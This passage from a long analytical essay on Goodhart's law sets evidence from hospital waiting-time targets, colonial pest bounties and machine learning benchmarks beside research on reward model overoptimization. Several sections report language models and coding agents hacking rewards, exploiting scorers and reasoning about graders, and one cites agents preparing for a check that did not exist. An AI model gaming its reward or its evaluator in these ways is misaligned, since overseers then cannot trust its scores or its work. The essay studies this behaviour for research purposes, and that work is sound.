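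The next step was to estimate the expected deaths among patients who left shortly before the deadline. Some would have left by then anyway, and others came from the slower and generally sicker group. Suppose 70% are of the first kind, with a death rate of 2%, and 30% are of the second, with a rate of 5%. The expected rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%. If only 2.5% die, the target has lowered the death rate by 0.4 points, or about 14%. These rates are invented, but Gruber and colleagues found a reduction of that size, and the version published in 2023 gives the same 14%.

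The calculation assumes that hospitals did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. Gruber and colleagues checked this with characteristics that a doctor can't change, such as age and arrival by ambulance, and found no meaningful difference. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to hide a benefit rather than create a false one. Deaths from strokes and lung disease fell, but deaths from cancer, which an hour in the emergency department should affect little, did not. These checks make a real benefit likely, though they can't rule out every difference between the patients.

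### Gaming and benefit from the same target

Gruber and colleagues also found clear distortion. Doctors admitted 12% more of the affected patients to a ward, but the extra admissions did not significantly increase procedures or days spent in hospital. Doctors probably made many of these admissions only to meet the deadline. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites an earlier analysis that found the same pattern. Hospitals admitted 66% of the patients who left in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21% of all patients.

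The extra admissions do not seem to explain the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most among patients with more serious diagnoses. The target shortened their waits more than other patients' waits, but it did not increase their admissions more. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but its effect on deaths hardly changed. In the terms of John and colleagues' diagram, hospitals treated patients faster, which raised both the proxy and the goal, and also made placeholder admissions, which raised only the proxy.

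Kelman and Friedman's finding of no distortion is therefore hard to extend to the later period. The fines may have produced behavior that was rare before, or a comparison of whole hospitals may have missed a change confined to patients near the deadline. The finding conflicts less with Bevan and Hood's account than it first appears, because their worst cases came from ambulance services and outpatient clinics. Even in emergency departments, a bad practice that inspectors found at a few hospitals might have little effect on national data.

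The 1% figure for miscoded records also misses some gaming, because it comes from a test of final digits. Recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and invented ones usually don't. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. The clock starts when a patient enters the department, so the record of such a visit would look normal. On the other hand, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If rewriting the times had been easy, many of them would presumably have done it to avoid the fines.

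The evidence on deaths is mixed. Silk (2024), in *National Emergency Access Targets*, reports a systematic review that found no evidence of change in the quality of care or in emergency-department deaths under the four-hour rule. The effect may be too small for such studies to detect. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target kept 17,800 patients alive for at least 30 days in 2012–13, or about one for every 700 visits. Hospitals also changed their staffing and computer systems when the target was introduced, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the deadline. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, draws on a separate analysis of complete national records and argues that waits well beyond four hours increase deaths among admitted patients. That supports the claim that shorter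 waits reduce deaths, but not the exact figure of 14%.

The benefit also shrinks with time, from 14% of expected deaths after 30 days to 3% after a year. Payments to hospitals for the affected patients rose by about 5%, mostly because of the extra admissions, so the gaming made the policy more expensive without cancelling its benefit. Gruber and colleagues calculate a cost of $43,000 per additional year of life, which is well below the American benchmark they cite, about $100,000, but slightly above the British range of $28,000 to $42,000.

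Elsewhere in the same health service, one large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. New and returning patients competed for the same appointments, so the hospital could shorten the wait for new patients by making returning patients wait longer. The emergency departments, by contrast, had a way to meet their target that also helped patients. Counting falsified records would not have revealed this difference, because the clinic's recorded waiting times may well have been accurate.

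The star ratings would not have revealed it either. Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its intensive care. They add that no one systematically audited the figures, and that the officials who might have ordered an audit gained from good results. This is close to Goodhart's remark about authorities that ignore manipulation when the figures suit them. When gaming goes unchecked, Bevan and Hood expect honest managers to learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and some of them to start gaming too. Managers' moral reluctance to game would then weaken, and gaming could keep rising without any increase in the reward. Bevan and Hood suggest unannounced inspections and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check, which would raise the chance of exposure without weakening the target.

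Bevan and Hood describe another problem, which involves no false reporting. A manager who beats a target may get a harder one next year, and so may have a reason to hold back. They quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. English ambulance services likewise tended to reach the 75% target and stop there. Some allegedly did so by moving depots from the countryside to towns, where ambulances could reach more people within eight minutes. Rural patients then waited longer.

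These studies show that stronger incentives can increase gaming, and that gaming can coexist with real progress. They do not show at what strength an incentive begins to do more harm than good. Finding that point would require measuring the goal directly at several incentive strengths, as researchers can do when they train a language model. The English fines allow a partial test because the penalty fell from $300 to $170 per late patient in 2015. Comparing admissions and deaths before and after the change could show how both respond to the size of the fine. Gruber and colleagues' data end in 2013, and their study compares the target with no target.

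## How overoptimization grows in learning systems, and whether the curves match

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first extensive measurements of how well a goal is met as optimization pressure increases. They studied *overoptimization*, optimizing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving or gets worse.

Measuring the curve precisely takes a very large number of judgments, and collecting them from people would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and treated its score as the goal. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons to serve as proxies. They optimized a language model against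 one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout without using it as a reward.

### The fitted curves

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score R well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

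R is zero for the starting model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. A larger α means faster gains at first, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Each method has its own values of α and β.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

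Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, with a gold score of 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can also work out how many candidates it takes to get there:

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
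| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Ten candidates are enough for 72% of the largest possible gain. After the peak, the gold score declines slowly and would not return to zero until n reached about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 put the peak at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. The score returns to zero at 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is much better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at the start, which cannot be right.

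KL divergence does not put the two methods on the same scale, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it to reach the same stage. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models delayed the decline. With reinforcement learning, α was almost the same across proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent, small changes in it have a large effect. In the example above, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 2.2.

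More data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range, √log M increases by only 40%. In some settings log M fits about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with log M,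 so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training the language model itself.

Neither size nor ordinary accuracy guarantees that a proxy will stay reliable when a system is optimized against it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits the scorer's weaknesses. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

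Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that other language models judged. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so we can't attribute this result to the reasoning. In a separate test, a version of one reasoning judge with 79% accuracy was more useful for training than a slightly later version with 82%.

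Two other changes, using a larger language model and penalizing KL divergence, had less effect than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a better gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

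### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. They connect α with the regressional type, because selecting for noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start. They connect β mainly with the extremal type, which arises as the language model moves away from the answers used to train the proxy. A causal problem, such as rewarding length because informative answers tend to be long, would look much like the regressional type in their data.

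Independent, normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall. But we can't conclude from the fit that the cause is extremal, because errors that depend on the goal could produce the same curve.

The curves do not cover the adversarial type. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. That warning matters more now than it did in 2022, because the agents that spent days in July 2026 preparing for a nonexistent check were already reasoning about how a scorer worked. We should be cautious about extending the curves to models like them.

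Every experiment of this design is also limited by its gold model, which is itself a proxy for what people want. The curves don't show any harm that the gold model fails to detect. The story-writing experiments show how serious this could be. In one setup, 94% of the stories from the model at its highest gold rating opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

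### Later curves

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that adjust a language model directly to fit people's choices between pairs of answers. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as they let the models move further from their starting point. The models allowed to move furthest often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

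The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the formula for best-of-n, fit about equally well. The hump is therefore much better established than its exact shape.

In programming tasks, the gold standard can be whether a program's output is correct, rather than another model's score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared two ways to choose the best of n programs. A learned verifier scored each program on surface features, and an execution-based verifier ran it on examples. In a language with six instructions, the share of correct outputs rose steadily with n under the execution-based verifier, reaching 0.83 at n = 2,048. Under the learned verifier, the share peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.10.

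The fall did not happen everywhere. In a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs, results under a weak learned verifier leveled off, at 0.191 for n = 256 and 0.184 for n = 4,096. Under a stronger one, they were still improving at n = 4,096. A peak may exist at a larger n, but nobody has shown that every imperfect proxy has one within a practical range.

Reddy M and Karmakar also used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on real Python problems, with four different sources of reward:

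| Source of reward | Highest test score during training | Final test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward model, never updated | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Same, updated with another model's judgments | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Same, updated with real test results | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Running the tests on every answer | 0.687 | 0.460 |

The updates used only a tenth of recent answers, so most of the benefit of real tests was available with far less testing. The ranking agrees with a 2022 prediction by Gao and colleagues. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. But each row of the table comes from a single run. Also, the "gold" measure here is the number of tests passed, which is the proxy in the example of the coding agent that rewrites its tests.

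*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an equally bad outcome under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

Accuracy does not always improve before it falls. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose, and accuracy fell from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 7%. At three checkpoints in the first tenth of training, accuracy was 50%, 44% and 33%, with no sign of an initial improvement. The model mostly stopped giving an answer line. It may have learned to avoid committing itself, or its padding may have used up the 256-token limit before it reached the answer. The reward did not depend on correct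 answers, so there was little reason for accuracy to improve first.

### Capability as a source of pressure

A more capable agent can search more effectively for ways to raise the proxy, so capability might act like optimization pressure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using a video game and simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment. They wrote nine flawed rewards and made the agents more capable through larger networks, longer training, finer control or better information. Greater capability lowered the true reward for five of the nine.

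In four of those five cases the agent's behavior changed suddenly. In one traffic task, the reward was average speed, although the goal was short journeys. Small networks slowed the traffic a little so that a car could join the highway. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast but left its passengers stuck. A smooth curve fitted to results from the small networks would not have predicted this change.

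More recent evidence on how capability affects overoptimization is mixed. In the Reddit experiments, the smallest models overoptimized soonest. But when Raychev and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked earlier (around step 130 of training) than one with 4 billion (around step 320). *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that larger models hack less, but some hacking remains at 32 billion parameters, even with a better reward. *SpecBench* (2026) finds less reward hacking in more capable coding agents and more on larger programs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five recent large models, hacking generally increased with task difficulty.

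These results may fit together if the effect of greater capability depends on how hard the task is for the model. Greater capability makes both the intended solution and the exploit easier to find. Even a small network could merge a car onto a highway, so larger networks had little left to learn except the exploit. On a hard programming task, a model may need the extra capability to find the intended solution at all.

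A model's earlier training also affects whether it learns to exploit a flawed reward. Most of the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) learned to do so only after the researchers had trained them on examples of hacking, and one model with 8 billion parameters did not learn even then.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and looked for the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Making more attempts at each problem could lead a model to reach it sooner, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up and earn a reward. Repeated runs with identical settings also gave different results. Even the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average.

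Most of these runs used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the developers of frontier models don't appear to have published comparable curves. The closest is Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of o3, which followed one large model through several stages of training. But it measured how much the model relied on its beliefs about the grader, not how well the model did its work.

### What counts as the dose in an organization?

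To compare these curves with the evidence from schools and hospitals, we have to decide what corresponds to the horizontal axis. The several candidates are not interchangeable.

| Kind of dose | Language models | Organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of the reward | Size of rewards relative to the KL penalty | Bonus, fine or threat of dismissal |
| Time under the same rule | Training steps | Years |
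| Number of options | Candidates in best-of-n | Pilots, applicants or project proposals |
| Capability | Model size, training, information | Skill, staff and software |
| Distance moved | KL divergence | Change in working practices, which studies rarely measure as a whole |

KL divergence measures how far behavior has moved, and money is one of the things that may move it. In the simplest models, the distance moved is proportional to the size of the incentive. Suppose a language model maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, and its proxy scores start out normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy shifts the average score up by 1/λ, with a KL divergence of 1/(2λ²). Doubling all the rewards is equivalent to halving λ, so it doubles d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the teacher example, a bonus of b led to b extra hours of tested work,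 so doubling the bonus also doubled the change.

Real people respond less regularly to incentives. In the die-roll experiments, much larger stakes hardly changed how much people lied. If more money doesn't increase the distance moved, a curve plotted against money can be flat even when a curve plotted against distance has a clear peak. Many published organizational results are plotted against money, while most of the machine learning results are plotted against distance.

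For most runs behind the 2022 reinforcement learning curve, the researchers used no explicit KL penalty and let training continue. KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to time. The closest organizational counterpart is therefore what happens over the years under an unchanged rule, such as American hospitals' growing use of their most expensive billing codes between 2011 and 2019. The response to stronger rewards or a larger fine is a weaker match.

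The vertical axes differ too. Studies of organizations usually measure gaming, and the onset of hacking in Deng and colleagues' runs is a similar measure. Their best measures of the goal itself are deaths after emergency treatment and, to a lesser extent, the supervised retests in Chicago. Deaths are in one respect a better measure than a gold model's score, because they are real outcomes that matter to patients. But they leave out pain, disability and much else that hospitals are meant to address.

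### Which features match

In both institutions and machine learning, early gains appear when the easiest way to raise the proxy also serves the goal. English emergency departments treated patients faster and fewer died, much as language models first improve on the gold score. Other cases on both sides show no visible gain. American hospitals raised their income by changing diagnosis codes, with little sign of better care, and the legal model raised its reward by adding jargon. The parallel is real, and John and colleagues' diagram of causes would lead us to expect it.

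Researchers have measured a peak only in learning systems. A single comparison, such as between having and not having the four-hour target, cannot locate a peak. In the best-of-n example, the gold score is 0.8 at both d = 1 and d = 4. Comparing either point with d = 0 would show the same benefit, even though more pressure would raise the score at d = 1 but lower it at d = 4. Finding a peak requires measurements at three or more levels of pressure, and an accurate estimate requires more than three.

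Direct evidence from language models shows that better measures reduce the harm from overoptimization, though accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't always identify the better measure. The organizational evidence covers only part of this claim. Automatic monitors stopped Chinese officials from understating pollution, and rules designed to account for manipulation predicted Kenyans' characteristics better than conventional rules did when people knew how the rules worked. Both results concern the accuracy of the measure. The curves for reward models also show that a better measure allows more pressure before outcomes begin to worsen, but neither organizational result shows this for regulators.

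Both learning systems and institutions can change suddenly, but the causes may differ. The traffic network found a new strategy once it was large enough, so its jump depended on capability. Teachers may all know how to cheat already and start only when the gain outweighs their moral reluctance, in which case the jump depends on the stakes. Evidence about one kind of jump is therefore little help in predicting where the other will occur.

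Even if the curves for institutions and learning systems both rose to a peak and then fell, that would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Almost any process with diminishing benefits and growing side effects produces such a curve. Fertilizer, for example, raises a crop's yield up to a point and then lowers it, because its benefits diminish while the damage from excess salts grows. A formula with two adjustable coefficients will fit many of these curves.

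### A study that would compare them

A more demanding test is whether results from language models predict how the curve shifts for people when the measure improves. Researchers could give people and language models the same task, proxy and judges. Suppose 1,000 writers answer customers' questions, and a reward model scores every answer. The researchers randomly assign each writer one of five bonuses per point, from nothing to several times normal pay, and one of two reward models, trained on 2,000 or 100,000 comparisons. This makes ten groups of 100. The writers see their scores and work for several weeks, so they have time to learn which answers score well. Experts who know neither the scores nor the bonuses then grade a sample of answers by whether they solved the customer's problem.

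The researchers would also train a language model on the same questions, using the same two reward models and five strengths of KL penalty. They should repeat every run several times because identical runs can differ considerably. The experts would grade the model's answers mixed in with the writers' answers.

Bonuses and nats have no common unit, but both groups have a proxy score, so the researchers could plot the experts' grades against the gain in that score. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked alike when plotted this way. Suppose the language model's grades peak at a gain of 1 point with the poorer reward model and 2 points with the better one. Before looking at the writers' results, the researchers would predict that the writers' grades also peak at about twice the gain with the better reward model. A correct prediction would be informative even if the writers peaked at quite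 different gains from the language model. The prediction would fail if the writers' grades never fell, which might happen if most writers refused to pad their answers for any bonus.

A second trial should vary the stakes for whole organizations, because individual writers are not an institution. A health service with 180 emergency departments could randomly assign 45 to each of four fines, $0, $100, $200 or $400 per late patient, with independent checks on the recorded times. The trial would have to track deaths as well as waiting times, and run long enough for hospitals to find whatever ways they can to meet the target. It would also need a rule for ending the larger fines early if deaths began to rise.

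## The case that the law is a selective generalization

Goodhart's law rests largely on examples, and people mostly collect examples in which something went wrong. They have little reason to report a measure that keeps working after it becomes a target. A skeptic can therefore ask whether the law describes targets in general or only the failures people remember.

### Failures make better stories

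Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets fail, and writers describe 40 of the failures but only 10 of the 950 successes. Someone who read all 50 accounts would conclude that 80% of targets fail, although the true figure is 5%.

Some researchers infer the law from selected cases. Thomas and Uminsky review cases including English waiting times and altered test scores in several American states, and conclude that "Metrics can, and will, be gamed." The cases show that metrics can be gamed but not that they will be, because in every case someone did game the metric. John and colleagues assembled their table of two dozen examples in a similar way, with a source for the "failure claim" in each row.

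One of those rows is the cobra story. In the usual version, people in Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty and released them when the bounty ended. John and colleagues cite the German economist Horst Siebert, whose 2001 book gave the "cobra effect" its name. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and notes that there is little historical evidence for it.

*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traces the cobra-breeding rumor through newspapers and government files. The bounties it documents were in places such as Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi. In Madras, monthly claims rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later. The government then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras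 for the money, but added that there seemed to be no limit to the number of wild snakes they could catch.

In 1877, officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage people to breed snakes, but they cited no case of it. Ten years later, the Bombay government consulted the local natural history society, whose secretary called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser on India, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because venomous snakes take so long to mature. The conservation group found no record from the time of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

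The best-known example of the law is a rumor, although the group wants people to stop using the term, and missing records cannot prove that nobody bred a snake. The naturalists also described what may have been a milder Goodhart effect. People collected snake eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. The naturalists approved, but many of the hatchlings would presumably have died anyway, so the bounty count would have overstated the benefit.

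The evidence for the Hanoi rat bounty is much better. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), the historian Michael Vann describes finding a folder in the French colonial archives with more than 100 sheets of daily rat kills, from the spring of 1902 to July. The daily totals began at 500 and at one point passed 20,000. The folder contained little explanation, so Vann spent about six years piecing the story together from other files, memoirs and medical records in France and Hanoi. Besides the tailless rats and the rat farms, he learned of a black market that brought rats to the city from across northern Vietnam.

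This is good evidence of gaming but weaker evidence of how much harm the gaming did. The sheets record only dead rats, so they can't show how many live ones remained or whether the population surged after the scheme ended. The discovery also illustrates the skeptic's point, because Vann opened the folder when he was bored with tax documents and its label, "destruction of animals in the city", sounded interesting. A bounty that had worked as intended would probably have left a less interesting file.

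The skeptic's argument undermines claims about how often targets fail, but not the claim that optimizing a proxy can cause failure. Jacob and Levitt compared Chicago classrooms before and after the stakes rose, which provides evidence about cause even if Chicago was an unusual city. Selection can also hide failures. China's air-pollution readings looked acceptable until automatic monitors replaced the officials, so an earlier survey of known failures would have missed this case. Published examples may therefore overstate or understate how often targets fail.

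### Measures that survive being targets

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies argues that Strathern's popular wording turned a technical point into a false generalization. It implies that no measure remains good once it becomes a target, but Davies gives three that do. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room. The number of infections can measure the progress of a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Central banks now mostly target inflation itself instead of the money stock, and Davies says their problems are different in kind from Goodhart's.

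The thermostat example also shows a difference between the two wordings of the law. Suppose keeping a house at 20°C takes one unit of fuel for every degree the outside air is below 20°C. With a thermostat, the furnace burns 10 units when it is 10°C outside and 20 units when it is 0°C, and the house stays at 20°C in both cases. If the owner set the furnace by guesswork instead, the house would generally be warmer when the furnace burned more fuel. The thermostat removes that correlation because fuel use varies while the indoor temperature stays the same.

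The thermostat therefore fits Goodhart's own sentence, since a statistical regularity has collapsed under pressure for control, but not the popular wording, since the temperature is still a good measure and the control has worked. So a vanished correlation is not enough to show that a target has failed.

In each of Davies's examples, the measure is nearly the same as the goal, so one could argue that they are not exceptions. But each leaves a small gap. A thermostat reads the temperature in one spot, so a lamp beneath it can leave the rest of the room cold. Health officials count *reported* infections, and a district judged by its reports could leave some out. A government could lower official inflation for a while by subsidizing the goods in the price index. These measures remain useful because exploiting the gap is impossible (a furnace cannot move a lamp), expensive, or easy for someone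 else to detect.

This fits John and colleagues' theory, which predicts trouble only if there are ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. But it makes the law much narrower than its popular wording, since we can then infer little from the law about measures very close to the goal.

Davies concludes that people should target what they care about, and calls "teaching to the test" a misleading name for "not testing for the outcomes you want". This is good advice when a regulator can measure the outcome and tie it to people's rewards, but often the regulator can't do both. John and colleagues point out that even with a continuous census of Hanoi's rats, the city would not have known whom to pay, because a resident who caught no rats would have benefited as much as one who caught a hundred.

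Davies also argues that large organizations cannot avoid targets, because anyone who measures an outcome and acts when the number is unsatisfactory is already using one. If that is right, we need to know which measures stay reliable as targets, and for how long. The popular wording of the law doesn't help, because it predicts that none do.

### Ten years on the same test

Machine learning provides a lot of counterevidence. Researchers usually judge an image classifier, a program that identifies what a photograph shows, by its accuracy on a fixed set of test images. Thousands of researchers reused the same test sets for years and kept whatever changes raised the score. In theory this should produce *adaptive overfitting*, in which models fit those particular images too closely and the score overstates their accuracy on new ones.

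Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most popular collections. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original procedures for selecting and labelling them. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

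That looks like a Goodhart effect until one compares old models with new ones. On ImageNet, the results closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 60% accuracy on the original test would get 46.4% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a gain of 20 points on the original test became a gain of about 22 on the new one. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because the most tuning had gone into them, but they tended to lose the least. The ranking of models hardly changed.

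The new images were probably just a little harder than the original ones. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers whether each candidate image showed the object in question. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when the new test set used the images that workers chose most often. It was 12 points lower than on the original test when the new set instead matched how often workers had chosen the original images. So the classifiers were more fragile than their scores suggested, but optimizing the scores does not seem to have caused this.

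Reusing the test set might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change the slope. To rule that out, researchers would need a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has such test sets. It randomly divides each competition's test data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but only the private part decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions. They chose competitions with at least 1,000 entries and a common scoring method, regardless of whether anyone suspected a problem.

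They found little overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 entries. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points in either direction. The other five had flawed or very small test sets. One had only 90 public examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. In the four largest of the 34 competitions, the gap among the top tenth of entries was at most about 1 point. However, a stricter statistical test found more small gaps than chance alone would produce, so there was probably some mild overfitting.

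The size of the test explains part of this. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent errors. The luckiest would score about 1.4 points too high on a test of 10,000 images, and about 14 points too high on a test of 100. The effect should be smaller in practice because the models researchers build tend to make similar predictions, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes.

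Researchers' habits may help too. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, so entrants learn little from small, lucky gains. They observed that researchers unintentionally follow this rule when they check only whether their latest model is well ahead of the previous best.

These results refute the claim that every measure fails once it becomes a target. They are weaker evidence about other ways proxies fail. The old test images are a sample of the images the models should recognize, so the proxy can diverge from the goal only through chance or overfitting to those images. Researchers could have cheated by training on the test images, but that would have broken an accepted rule. The bounty hunters of Hanoi had many more ways to game their measure.

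### Benchmarks that lost their value

Other machine learning benchmarks have held up less well. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people ask two anonymous language models the same question and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

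Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that publishes only the higher score still gains from it. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing different versions, but their figures conflict, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

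In *Our response*, Arena's organizers reply that the bias soon disappears as new votes arrive, and promise to mark some scores as provisional until then. New votes remove luck, as a new exam does, but not the advantage of picking whichever version best suits Arena voters' tastes. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from the organizers had ignored the main complaint, that companies can hide their weaker results.

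A separate experiment gives better evidence of a Goodhart effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. The experiment shows how much a company could gain by training for the leaderboard, but not how many companies did so. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

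SWE-bench Verified is harder to classify. This benchmark contains 500 problems from real software projects, and developers used it widely to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning it.

One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These faults were there from the start, and they made the scores too low because the tests rejected correct work. This would have happened even if no developer had cared about the scores.

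The other reason was that models had seen answers during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts. Such exposure inflates scores, but it is a Goodhart effect only insofar as the pursuit of high scores caused it. Developers train on public code anyway, so much of the exposure may have been accidental. The benchmark's popularity probably increased it, since people discussed the problems widely online.

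The two faults also interacted. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, while the best model already scored 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that a capable programmer would fail. Passing some of these took knowledge of a requirement that the problem didn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a memorized detail from the software's release notes. The benchmark may have distinguished weak models from strong ones quite well but still ranked the best models partly on memorized information. This resembles extremal Goodhart and can happen without deliberate gaming.

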